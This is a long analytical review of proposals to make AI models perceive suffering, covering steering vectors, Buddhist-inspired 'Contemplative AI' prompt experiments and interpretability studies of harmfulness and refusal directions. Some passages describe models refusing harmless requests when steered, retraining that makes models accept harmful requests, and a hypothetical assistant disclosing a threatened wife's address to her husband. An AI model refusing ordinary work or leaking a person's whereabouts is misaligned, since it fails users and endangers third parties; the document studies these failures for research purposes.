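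Attention heads are a sensible place to intervene, since an adapter there could carry more of the borrower's remark about food through to the reply. But Bombaerts and colleagues call a transformer's attention "purely mathematical" and claim only a functional likeness to human attention, in that both direct limited resources to what matters. Even that likeness is loose, because a head computes weights for every token regardless of its importance, and does so whether the text is a flattering lie or a just description. In Murdoch's terms this is at most looking, not attention. Bombaerts and colleagues also match queries, keys and values to three stages of human attention (alerting, orienting and executing), but they say this pairing needs further analysis.

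### Two customers

Suppose the lender's assistant has to describe two customers from their files before it writes to them. Earlier agents called the first customer rude and chaotic because she hangs up when they ring in the morning. Her file also shows that she works nights at a hospital. They called the second customer controlling and threatening. He took out loans in his wife's name, and on a recorded call he threatened her with consequences if she spoke to the lender again.

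We can show what a fixed vector does by giving each description an illustrative score from −1 (harshest) to +1 (kindest).

| | Agents' description | Just description | After adding 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night worker | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Threatening husband | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The shift gives an accurate view of the night worker, who was asleep rather than rude. But it also makes the husband seem unremarkable, perhaps a firm man who looks after the family's money. An assistant that saw him this way might discuss his wife's account with him or tell him where she now lives.

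A smaller shift doesn't solve the problem. Adding 0.4 moves the night worker to −0.2, which is still too harsh, and the husband to −0.4, which is already too kind. If *r* is the model's present description of a person and *j* is the just description, the correction needed is *j* − *r*. A single vector works for everyone only if this correction is the same for everyone, and it isn't, because the model misjudges people in different ways.

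In a real model the vector has thousands of dimensions, so it might soften the tone of the husband's description and leave the facts intact. The assistant would then still know about the threats but describe them pleasantly. That would do less harm, but it would only be a change of style. Bombaerts and colleagues themselves warn that vector arithmetic could reduce a moral practice to "mere stylistic preference adjustment", and they admit that Murdoch gives little guidance on how to respond lovingly to a violent dictator.

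Murdoch would probably have objected to the vector for another reason. Her four pairs of words describe how M came to see D after looking hard at her, and the vector encodes the words but not the attention that led M to them. In *The Idea of Perfection*, she warns that words themselves contain no wisdom, though saying them to a particular person at a particular time may occasion it. She adds that "a smart set of concepts may be a most efficient instrument of corruption", and a model that had learned to call every threatening man protective would have such a set.

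### How a defender could repair the proposal

A defender could first argue that loving attention does not imply approval. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that people can direct loving attention at someone whose faults they fully recognise. The description of the husband should then become more detailed but not kinder. It should include what he did, what he may do next, and perhaps that he has lost his job and is frightened himself, though none of this makes the threats less serious.

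One repair is to add the vector only where a harsh description is unfair, so that the model computes *e*(X) + *g*(X)*v*, with *g*(X) near one for the night worker and near zero for the husband. This would give the right results, but computing *g* requires reading the file and judging whether the evidence supports what the agents wrote. That judgment is most of what Murdoch means by attention, and the vector adds little to a model that can already make it.

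If Murdoch mainly wants to free people from bad views, as Katsafanas reads her, an engineer could instead look for the direction that represents a particular distortion and remove it. The training pairs might match descriptions by people with a grudge or a stake with descriptions of the same individuals by disinterested observers. Then the night worker would no longer seem rude, but the husband would still seem threatening because the recording supports it. This is closer to Murdoch, and to the Buddhist correction for self-centredness, than adding kindness is. However, the husband's wife has a very large stake in how the lender sees him, and she is right about him. A filter that discounted interested testimony could dismiss her account, so it would need to distinguish having a stake from being wrong.

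The contrastive loss looks easier to repair than the vector, because its examples can include people who deserve a harsh description. For the husband, the attentive description would mention the threats, and the one to avoid would be "a protective husband". For the night worker, the attentive description would mention her shifts. A model trained on enough such cases might learn to compare descriptions with evidence rather than to prefer soft words. It might also learn to say that it doesn't know. M had known D for a long time, but an assistant may have only six emails and an old note. If the file left out the hospital job, the most attentive thing the assistant could do would be to ask the customer when she would like a call.

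People would still have to decide which descriptions were just, and Murdoch thinks nobody can write down the standard for this in advance. Gomes explains in *Iris Murdoch on God, Good, and the Limits of Science* that, for Murdoch, an ideal of perfection guides attention, and people's concepts deepen as they try to live up to it. On this view, no fixed set of public rules captures how they should apply those concepts. This is a strong objection to a formula such as adding *v*, but a weaker one to learning from examples, since a trained network need not contain a list of rules. The examples would still reflect what the people who wrote them could see at the time, so developers would have to keep revising them. Murdoch says M could get help from someone who knew D and whose concepts M could understand, and a model would need similar help from people who knew the customers.

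Gomes also attributes to Murdoch the view that attention informs and motivates at once, so a person who really sees another's need is already moved by it. John McDowell developed this idea into a theory of virtue. The arithmetic of the vector doesn't guarantee the same link between seeing and motivation in a model, because a kinder representation of a customer might not change the letter.

Researchers could test any of these repairs with pairs of files that differ only in whether the evidence supports the harsh description. The model's account of the customer should become kinder when the evidence doesn't support that description and stay the same when it does, and its letters should change to match. Bombaerts and colleagues call for studies of whether their vectors produce moral sensitivity or only change the wording, but they have not run any.

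## Who has proposed building AI on Buddhist lines, and what have they tested?

The most developed Buddhist proposal is Contemplative AI, by Laukkonen and colleagues, a group of meditation researchers, philosophers and an AI engineer. They posted it in April 2025 as *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* and later retitled it *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike Bombaerts and colleagues, they have run experiments, though these tested only prompts.

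They expect rules and oversight to fail once an AI is far more capable than its overseers, so they want good conduct built into the AI's model of the world. They give the example of a climber so intent on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured person. They argue that he would not dismiss the person's suffering so easily if he were fully present to it.

### Four principles

Laukkonen and colleagues take four principles from Buddhism and match them to ways an advanced AI could go wrong.

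| Principle | What the AI should do | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Watch its own reasoning and correct it | Hidden subgoals and biases |
| Emptiness | Treat every goal, belief and value as provisional | Pursuing one goal at any cost; rigid moral rules |
| Non-duality | Stop treating the line between itself and others as fundamental | Seeking power; exploiting others |
| Boundless care | Work to relieve the suffering of all beings | Indifference |

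They say they chose principles that describe reality rather than prescribe conduct. Emptiness and non-duality fit that description, but boundless care tells the AI what to work for. They include it because the other principles might remove harmful drives without supplying benevolent ones. Harris similarly worried that someone who accepted non-self might become apathetic.

To make the principles precise, they use active inference, a theory from neuroscience. An agent in this theory has a model of the world, and it revises its beliefs and acts so as to reduce a quantity called free energy, roughly the mismatch between what the model predicts and what the agent senses. For emptiness they write

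*F* = ∫ *q*(*s*) log [ *q*(*s*) / ( *p*(*o*|*s*) *p*(*s*)^α ) ] d*s*

Here *p*(*s*) is the agent's prior belief that the world is in state *s*, *p*(*o*|*s*) is the probability of its observation *o* in that state, and *q*(*s*) is its updated belief. *F* is lowest when *q*(*s*) is proportional to *p*(*o*|*s*)*p*(*s*)^α. Lowering α gives prior beliefs less weight, which is their version of holding beliefs lightly.

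Suppose the debt assistant assigns a 95% probability to a borrower being a routine late payer and 5% to the borrower being in danger. The remark about food is ten times as likely to come from someone in danger as from a routine late payer. With α = 1, the probability of danger after the remark is 34%. Lowering α to 0.5 gives the remark much more influence, and the probability becomes 70%.

But a lower α weakens good beliefs as well as bad ones. Suppose the assistant assigns a 95% probability that the threatening husband means harm when he asks for his wife's new address, and he then tells a story that an innocent man would be ten times as likely to tell as a man who means harm. The probability that he means harm falls to 66% with α = 1 and to 30% with α = 0.5.

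The formula for boundless care adds other people's wellbeing, *w*, and the agent's possible courses of action, *u*:

*F*care = ∫ *q*(*s*,*w*,*u*) log [ *q*(*s*,*w*,*u*) / ( *p*(*o*|*s*,*w*,γ) *p*(*s*,*w*|*u*) *p*(*u*) ) ] d*s* d*w* d*u*

The number γ sets how much weight the agent gives to signs of others' distress, so raising it directly makes distress more salient. But it doesn't make the agent treat distress as bad, and the ruthless debt collector could also have a high γ. The agent will try to relieve distress only if its priors favour courses of action that leave other people well, and an engineer who sets those priors is choosing an objective.

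### Care as a measure of intelligence

Boundless care builds on *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* by Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022). They define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and the state it is trying to reach, and care as concern to relieve stress. In their account, an agent's intelligence depends on the range of stress it can care about and act on. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it now, while a person can save for a grandchild's education. The bodhisattva's vow extends this range as far as possible by covering all beings, and they recommend it as a design principle for AI.

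Their account is partly about perception, since an agent has to detect a stranger's stress before relieving it. It also gives the agent the objective of relieving as much stress as it can reach, and it adds a reason to expect that objective to widen as the agent develops. Laukkonen and colleagues go further and write that scaling intelligence and scaling compassion "become synonymous".

Defining intelligence in terms of care doesn't establish that a system's care will grow with its abilities. A system could be excellent at mathematics or persuasion and care about nobody. Doctor and colleagues could call it less intelligent in their sense, but it would be no less powerful. They offer a conceptual argument but no experiment in which care grows with ability.

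### Three ways to build the principles in

Laukkonen and colleagues describe three routes. The most ambitious is a new architecture, based on active inference, that builds in the principles as adjustable quantities. They concede that the technology is immature and also suggest smaller changes to existing language models, such as adding a step in which an agent considers everyone its next action might affect. Of the methods they list, self-other overlap training is the closest to representation training. They present it as a technical counterpart of non-duality.

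Another approach is a written charter of contemplative principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers in light of the principles, and a separate classifier blocks answers that violate them. One proposed clause makes relieving suffering "the foundational criterion" for interpreting all the others, and another requires the model to treat no single objective as final. These clauses conflict, because a clever argument could persuade the model to stop caring if it treats care as provisional like everything else, but if it makes an exception for care, it has a fixed objective.

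In the last route, developers reward a model for written reasoning that shows the four qualities, for example by questioning a rigid assumption. Laukkonen and colleagues see an early sign of mindfulness in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that stopped partway through a maths problem to reconsider its approach. But the model had learned to solve maths problems correctly, and reconsidering helps with that whether or not a model cares about anyone. Laukkonen and colleagues admit that rewards which "authentically reflect contemplative principles" are hard to design. A model could learn to write compassionate reasoning without changing its actions, and still send the borrower the same letter.

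Mindfulness and emptiness mostly fit the group's aim of shaping how an AI encodes its goals rather than what those goals are. Non-duality fits in part, because it changes how the AI represents itself and others but also requires it not to favour itself. Boundless care is an objective stated in contemplative terms. Even the group's example of an AI that stays present to human needs has "a representation of human needs in its objective function", so someone has already specified those needs as part of its objective.

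### What the experiments measured

Laukkonen and colleagues changed only the prompt in their experiments and have not built any of these systems. Any added text alters a model's hidden states, but the researchers didn't measure how, so the results are not direct evidence about representations.

The experiment in the first version of the paper used 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests on subjects such as self-harm, hate speech and defamation that could lead a model to give a harmful answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each request under seven conditions. One left the request unchanged, four each added text about a different principle, and one added all four principles. In the seventh, called prior relaxation, the model first wrote about its possible biases, the harm its answer might do and the ethics of the case. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 0 to 100.

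| Condition | Mean score | Gain over unchanged request |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Combining all four principles in one prompt raised the score by 0.96 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is large by the usual conventions. But the grading favoured the contemplative prompts. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, and admitting uncertainty another 10%. The combined prompt asked for compassion and honesty about uncertainty. If the overall score followed these weights, a 38-point rise on wisdom, empathy and guidance would explain the whole gain without any answer becoming less harmful. Laukkonen and colleagues break the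 scores down by type of hazard but not by criterion.

Their sample answers show both kinds of change. When a man asked how to manipulate his girlfriend into staying, GPT-4o refused even without the added text, and suggested honest conversation and respect for her choice. With the contemplative prompt it also steered him away from manipulation, and the answer differed mostly in tone, with more warmth and some remarks about impermanence. But when someone asked for the easiest way to impugn a person's character, the model gave some advice without the added text, and proposed a respectful conversation when the text was included.

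No condition simply told the model, in ordinary words and at similar length, to think about harm. The prior relaxation prompt came closest, although it also included a sentence about emptiness, and it produced more than half of the full gain. Much of the effect may therefore come simply from asking the model to consider ethics. The emptiness prompt did worst, perhaps because it told a model facing a harmful request to treat its rules as flexible guidelines.

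The results also don't show that the principles work better together. All four combined scored 3.1 points higher than boundless care alone. The test applies the same significance threshold to every pair of conditions, and the 5.2-point difference for emptiness fell short of it, so the 3.1-point difference does too. All seven conditions used the same 100 requests, so comparing scores request by request might have been more sensitive.

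These requests also provide little evidence about salience in the debt case, where the borrower's remark is a passing comment in a message about something else. On AILuminate, the danger is in what the user asks for, and the added text includes an instruction to look for it.

### Cooperation and being exploited

Laukkonen and colleagues report in the abstract of the later version that contemplative prompts also increase cooperation and joint reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with *d* above 7. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of results within each condition, so a rise in cooperation from 50% to 57% would give a *d* of 7 if the spread were one percentage point. We therefore can't tell from *d* alone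 how much more the model cooperates, because a huge *d* can result from very consistent behavior.

Shimo, a software developer, tried something similar on three small models in *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*. Each model played 20 rounds against six fixed strategies, with and without a prompt based on the four principles. With the prompt, cooperation rose from 52.5% to 99.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 61.7% to 70.0% in Qwen 3.5 9B and from 75.0% to 87.5% in GPT-4o-mini. Each model played only once under each condition, so the smaller differences could be chance.

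One opponent defected in every round. Without the prompt, Qwen 2.5 cooperated with it once in 20 rounds and lost 19 points to 24. With the prompt, it cooperated 19 times and lost 1 to 96. Their joint reward rose from 43 to 97, because a round in which one player exploits the other is worth 5 points in total and a round of mutual defection only 2. Joint reward can therefore rise when a model lets itself be exploited. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against compassion without wisdom, and Qwen 2.5's play looks like an example.

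Shimo concludes that more capable models resist moral prompts, but the wording of the prompt may matter more. In the code repository linked to the post, *contemplative agent rules*, Qwen 3.5 cooperated 62.5% of the time with no prompt, 68.3% with Shimo's prompt, and 91.7% with a prompt that follows Laukkonen and colleagues' wording. Cooperation against these opponents is also not a good measure of care, because a selfish player would cooperate for most of the game with an opponent that copies its last move.

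*Toward Contemplative LLM* (Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that may allow more systematic tests of contemplative principles. It is designed for trying different models, measures and benchmarks in mental health, where researchers have mostly built a new test for each study. The framework can already reproduce earlier results in that field, but the part that would add contemplative prompts is still under development, so it has produced no results on contemplative principles yet.

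Better benchmarks still would not test the claim about perception. To test that claim, researchers would have to check whether a contemplative prompt makes a model represent the borrower's distress more strongly than an ordinary prompt does, and whether weakening that representation removes any kindness from the letter.

### Hershock and human attention

The philosopher Peter Hershock is more concerned with how AI affects people's perception than with improving an AI's own. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he describes an economy in which people trade their attention and data for convenience. AI systems learn what people want, supply it, and learn from the response. In Buddhism, karma is the process by which repeated intentions and actions shape what a person goes on to experience and want. Hershock thinks these systems speed it up. People are no more satisfied, because getting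 better at getting what they want also makes them better at wanting.

On this view, an AI that did exactly what its users wanted could still harm them, because it would strengthen whatever desires and conflicts they already had. Hershock mainly proposes that people train their attention and deliberate together about what technology is for. In the debt case, he might look at what happened before the borrower wrote the email. Perhaps the lender's app had learned when the borrower was most likely to want something and offered credit at that moment.

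Perception is more central to Hershock's argument than to the other proposals, but he is concerned with human perception. His argument is therefore less useful for agents that act with nobody watching, like the ones that booked the spa session. It also raises a problem for boundless care. An assistant that soothed every discomfort as soon as it appeared would relieve suffering, but its users might become less able to bear discomfort or to notice anyone else's. Researchers could not detect this by grading the model's answers, so they would have to follow its users for months or years.

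## What do language models represent about harm?

To make a borrower's distress more salient to a model, an engineer first has to find where the model represents it. Interpretability researchers have mostly looked instead for where models represent the harmfulness of a user's request, because developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests. But a probe that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers could be detecting either the harmfulness of the request or the coming refusal. Earlier work often treated the two as the same.

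### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished models' representations of harmfulness from their representations of refusal. In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens follow the user's request to mark where it ends. Zhao and colleagues read the hidden states of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token.

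A model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so its mistakes help show whether it represents harm separately from refusal. The team collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They checked whether the hidden states for these mistakes were more similar to those for harmful requests the model had correctly refused or to those for harmless requests it had correctly answered.

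| The model's mistake | At the end of the request, it resembles | At the end of the formatting, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
| Refused a harmless request | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

At the end of the request, hidden states group by whether the request is harmful, and a few tokens later they group by whether the model is about to refuse. When a model refuses a harmless request, it often still represents the request as harmless. A developer who saw only the refusal might think the model had judged the request harmful, and try to correct a judgment that was already right.

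Another possible explanation for this comparison is that the formatting tokens may also carry harmfulness, and the model changes its assessment between the two places. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues used steering. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and a refusal direction in a similar way at the last formatting token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions is only about 0.1, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are at right angles. But adding either one to the hidden states for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the directions mean different things.

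Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a user's request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so that recognizing harm and refusing the request call for opposite answers. In their example, the user wants to make a cake.

| | Normal answer | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
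| User wants to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb question is the more telling test of the refusal direction. If that direction carried harmfulness, adding it should have made the model more certain that a bomb could cause harm. Instead the answer became "No", which suggests that adding the direction makes words of refusal more likely whatever the question is. The harmfulness direction doesn't seem to do the same for words of agreement such as "Certainly", because adding it to an ordinary request makes the model refuse rather than comply. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the harmfulness direction carries information about harm, and that the model uses this information when it answers.

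Zhao and colleagues also found that retraining a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its representation of their harmfulness. Used as a detector, that representation identified 75% of one class of harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's training. Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to screen requests, identified 17.8%. These results fit the claim that models have knowledge they don't act on. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the two directions.

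*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) gives a finer-grained way to locate the two signals. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads to the hidden state, then adds the output of a feed-forward network. The framework measures how much information about harmfulness each addition contains and, separately, how much it changes the evidence that the model will refuse.

### More than one harmfulness direction

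The models in Zhao's experiments had all been through assistant training. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested 12 small models from four families, each family in three versions: after initial training, after assistant training, and with the tendency to refuse removed. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. When a new harmful request was compared with a new harmless one, the harmful one scored higher on this direction about 98% of the time. The figure hardly differed between the three versions, so models seem to learn the distinction from ordinary text, before anyone trains them to refuse.

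The 98% figure overstates how well a detector would work in use. When Llorente-Saguer limited false alarms to 1% of harmless requests, the detector caught about 80% of harmful ones. Probes can also succeed for trivial reasons. All the harmful requests in one standard collection end with a full stop and most of the harmless ones in another don't, so a program that checked only punctuation could separate them almost perfectly. The direction still worked after Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation and included harmless requests that look harmful on the surface, so it doesn't depend only on full stops or alarming words.

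But it isn't the only such direction. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer of each assistant model in two ways, by taking the highest value of each number across the request's tokens and by using only the last token. The resulting directions were 73° apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless requests well. The direction a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how they read the layer, though part of this angle is probably Zhao's distinction again, since reading the last token is also the usual way to find a refusal direction.

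How a model represents harm also depends on the subject and the stage of training. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. In Gemma 3, assistant training rotated the harmfulness direction by 73°. The direction found before that training caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the trained model, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted direction. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports a milder effect in another model, where directions from late in initial training could steer the finished assistant a little, and directions from any later stage steered it much better. An engineer who wanted to strengthen a harmfulness direction would have to specify which one and find it again after each round of training.

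A request to write to a borrower about a repayment plan isn't harmful in this sense, so none of these directions would help the debt assistant much. The assistant would need some representation of good and bad that applies to what people do and what happens to them.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

Liga and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce moral verdicts and asked whether those parts are specific to morality. A prompt like the one about stealing medicine for a dying child has moral content, but it also asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these.

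They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, so that one version is better than the other by some standard:

| Standard | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host |
| Taste | Trimming the hedges of a historic mansion | Hacking the hedges |
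| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting the statistic |

Other pairs described good or bad things and situations that didn't involve anyone's conduct. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the team kept the 227 pairs on which the annotators mostly agreed. Fourteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters then completed each phrase, both with "is morally" at the end and with just "is".

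To find out what each attention head contributes, the team ran a model on the worse phrase but copied in one head's output from its run on the better phrase. If copying the output of head *h* moves the answer to pair *i* by *e*(*i*,*h*), that head's share of the effect is

share(*i*,*h*) = |*e*(*i*,*h*)| / Σ |*e*(*i*,*k*)|

where the sum runs over all the heads *k* in the model. On a separate set of prompts they had already picked out, in each model, the ten heads that best distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. If these heads were specifically moral, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Models judge cruelty to a child with the same heads as they judge rudeness to a host.

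These heads account for four to five times as much of the models' preference for the better phrase as ten heads picked at random, and removing them reduces that preference by about a fifth to a quarter. The team also tested the models on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark written by other researchers. Removing the heads cut the difference the models showed between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for random heads.

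One of the smaller results bears more directly on suffering. The heads carry about a fifth more of the effect when a pair concerns someone's conduct than when it concerns a thing, such as the taste of strawberries. To test whether the heads were responding to norms, the team wrote 58 further pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody has done wrong, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. When the prompt left out the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about conduct, so the difference was between people and things rather than a sensitivity to norms. Losing a raffle is much less serious than going hungry, but the result suggests that models use these heads for what is good or bad for someone, whether or not anyone is to blame.

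The shared mechanisms also make steering imprecise. Liga and colleagues computed a direction from acceptable and unacceptable versions of the non-moral pairs and added it to the hidden states. In all 14 models, this made both versions look better for every kind of pair. The loving attention vector had the same fault in the case of the two customers.

### Features that respond to a word

In the same study, Liga and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features that were more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones, but these features were mostly detecting the word "morally". In all 14 autoencoders they examined, the features responded to phrases with no moral content, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", at 70–99% of the strength they showed for moral phrases. When the team removed "morally" from the moral phrases, the response fell to between 1% and 33% of its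 former level. An engineer who amplified these features to make an assistant more ethical might only make it react more strongly to "morally", which the borrower's email doesn't contain.

The models do have information about what kind of matter is at stake. When given some examples and then a prompt ending in "is a matter of", every model gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen in 81–92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. In eight of the smaller models, the team also removed or replaced the direction for moral words at the point where the model forms its verdict. This weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2–11% in seven of them, and affected the other pairs less or not at all. So the information has a small influence on the verdict.

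To test whether models distinguish harm to others from harm to oneself, the team wrote 23 "twins", pairs of scenarios with the same act and nearly the same words but a different victim. One twin compares driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. The team tested 14 models with two forms of prompt. The models judged the version that endangers someone else more severely in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and there was no clear difference in the other 17. A classifier trained on hidden states from the main pairs picked out the version about harm to others in 90% of the twins, so the distinction appears more consistently in the hidden states than in the verdicts.

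This is roughly what most people think about seatbelts, but it differs from Śāntideva's view, which gives a person's own pain and other people's the same weight. It also doesn't show whether a model favours itself, because "your own" in the phrase refers to the driver, not the model.

All these results concern short phrases and one-word verdicts from fairly small models. Even the assistant models were completing raw text, not holding a conversation. When models chose between two options instead of completing a phrase with an evaluative word, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

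### Is the shared moral direction only emotion?

Other researchers have mapped where moral concepts lie relative to one another. Most use Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from psychology and sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. The care foundation concerns harm to people.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one probe for each of the six foundations in three open models that had not been trained as assistants. Each probe learned to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones, and its weights gave a direction for that foundation. The average cosine similarity between the directions in the main model was about 0.26, on a scale where a value near 1 would mean a single detector for moral content and 0 would mean the foundations had nothing in common. The directions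 are therefore mostly distinct but share something. Directions built the same way for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, had an average similarity of only 0.013.

Researchers don't yet know what the moral directions have in common. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and their neutral partners are not, so the common part could be emotional intensity. To test this, researchers would need several kinds of sentence that are charged but not moral, perhaps about illness, bereavement and narrow escapes. If the directions for these sentences overlapped with one another and with the moral directions as much as the moral directions overlap among themselves, emotion would probably explain the result. Reblitz-Richardson describes a control of this kind but did not run it. The findings of Liga and colleagues suggest the common part could also be evaluation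 in general, because these probes never had to distinguish moral wrongs from bad manners.

This matters in the debt assistant example, where the borrower mentions food in a flat tone, while another customer might write in capitals about a late fee of a few pounds. An assistant that gave more weight to emotionally intense messages would attend to the complaint about the fee and could miss that the borrower is going hungry.

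The directions also vary with the examples used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson computed them again from short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. In the largest of the three models, the two versions of the care direction had a cosine similarity of 0.19, which is more than chance would produce but still puts them about 79° apart. One set had only five scenarios per foundation, so noise may explain much of the gap. Still, a care direction computed from one set of examples may not match one computed from another.

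Conflicts between moral foundations add a further difficulty. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's dilemmas, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Each type of dilemma had its own direction, and on average only about 12% of it lay in the plane of the two foundations in conflict. That is 2.7 times as much as for unrelated foundations, so the model's representation of a dilemma does build on the two foundations. The rest of the direction may represent the conflict itself or just the style of a story. Strengthening care would therefore act on only a small part of how a model represents the borrower's hunger and the lender's fair claim together.

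*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared moral violations with breaches of convention in 14 larger models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all seven models without assistant training, directions for the five moral foundations could separate Reddit posts that people had labelled, though the lowest scores were not far above chance. Assistant training made care stand out much more in Llama 3.1 8B. It made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B, so developers can evidently weaken a model's representation of care without meaning to.

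Yu and colleagues also broke the care direction down into sparse autoencoder features. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, these fell into groups that they describe as tracking "physical suffering" and "emotional distress". This is the most direct sign in any of these studies that a model represents suffering as such. Another language model wrote the descriptions after reading the texts that most activated each feature, and people checked them. This procedure doesn't show whether a feature represents suffering or only words like "agony", a difference worth checking because some features turned out to detect the word "morally".

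Steering along the foundation directions changed how strongly the models' questionnaire answers endorsed the matching values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the change was nearly proportional to the steering strength. The questionnaire didn't test whether steering also changes how the models act.

### Us and them

Even a model with a good representation of suffering might apply it unevenly. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) studied how models continue sentences about "us" and "them". It tested four older models (two sizes of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) on 660 prompts covering 165 identities, from political and religious groups to professions. It scored each continuation by subtracting the probability of unhappy words from that of happy words, using a list of words that people had rated for happiness.

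In another test, each model wrote short passages from matched prompts. All four wrote more positively about "us" than about "them". The gap was largest in Llama 2, at 0.228 against 0.119, and about half that size in the others.

The team then traced which connections between a model's components contribute most to positive continuations about the in-group and to negative ones about the out-group. In the smaller GPT-2 model, the 300 most important connections for each overlapped by 76%. In Llama 3 they overlapped by 33%, still far above chance. Favouring one's own group and disparaging another therefore seem to be partly separate processes in Llama 3, so training that removed the hostility could leave the favouritism in place.

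Removing either would be hard. When the team disrupted the top 1% of connections in Llama 3, the bias score fell by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for the same number of random connections, but the model also became worse at language in general. Training designed to reduce the bias also changed which connections mattered most, and none of Llama 3's 300 most important in-group connections remained in the top 300.

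Prama and colleagues measured the tone of continuations, not how much weight a model gives to anyone's pain. A model could write warmly about "us" and still respond equally to both groups' suffering. The pattern is still a reason to check whether models represent both groups' distress equally, because a lender's files refer to the company as "we" and the borrowers as "they". Researchers could give a model the same remark about having stopped eating, vary the writer's nationality or religion, or whether the file describes the writer as one of us or one of them, and compare how strongly the model represents the distress. They would need to be careful with the probe, because if its training examples came mostly from one group, it could detect that group's distress better even where the model represented everyone's equally well.

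### Requests, violations and suffering

A harmful request, a broken norm and a suffering person can occur together or separately:

| Message | Harmful request? | Broken norm? | Someone suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to make a bomb | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| An employee admits lying about a finished report | No | Yes | No |
| A borrower mentions having stopped eating | No | No | Yes |

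Zhao and colleagues measured the harmfulness of requests, as did Llorente-Saguer. Liga and colleagues mostly measured violations of moral and other norms. The care direction that Yu and colleagues found comes closer to suffering, but they built it from scenarios in which one person treats another badly. It therefore mixes the victim's pain with the wrongdoer's fault, whereas nobody in the email has wronged the borrower.

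Strengthening the wrong representation could make things worse. Adding the harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the debt assistant might refuse to write to the borrower. A stronger representation of norm violation might draw its attention to the four missed payments, since breaking a promise to pay is also a violation. To respond to the remark about food, the assistant needs a representation of suffering that doesn't depend on a harmful request or on anyone being at fault.

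The raffle phrases and the two groups of care features suggest that models have something of this kind, but none of these studies separates it from blame, tone and vocabulary. Researchers could try to separate them with minimal pairs. "I've stopped eating, so Friday's payment should be fine" and "I've stopped smoking, so Friday's payment should be fine" have the same form and calm tone, and in both the writer has saved some money. Other pairs could use violent words where nobody is hurt, as when a reviewer calls a film torture. A probe that passed both tests, on messages from many kinds of people, would be much better evidence than any harmfulness score that a model represents the borrower's suffering.

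## Does registering a harm change what a model does?

A probe could show that the debt assistant represents the borrower's hunger, but the assistant might still send the letter unchanged. Much of the research on whether representations of harm affect a model's behavior is again about harmful requests.

### When a harmful purpose spoils a correct answer

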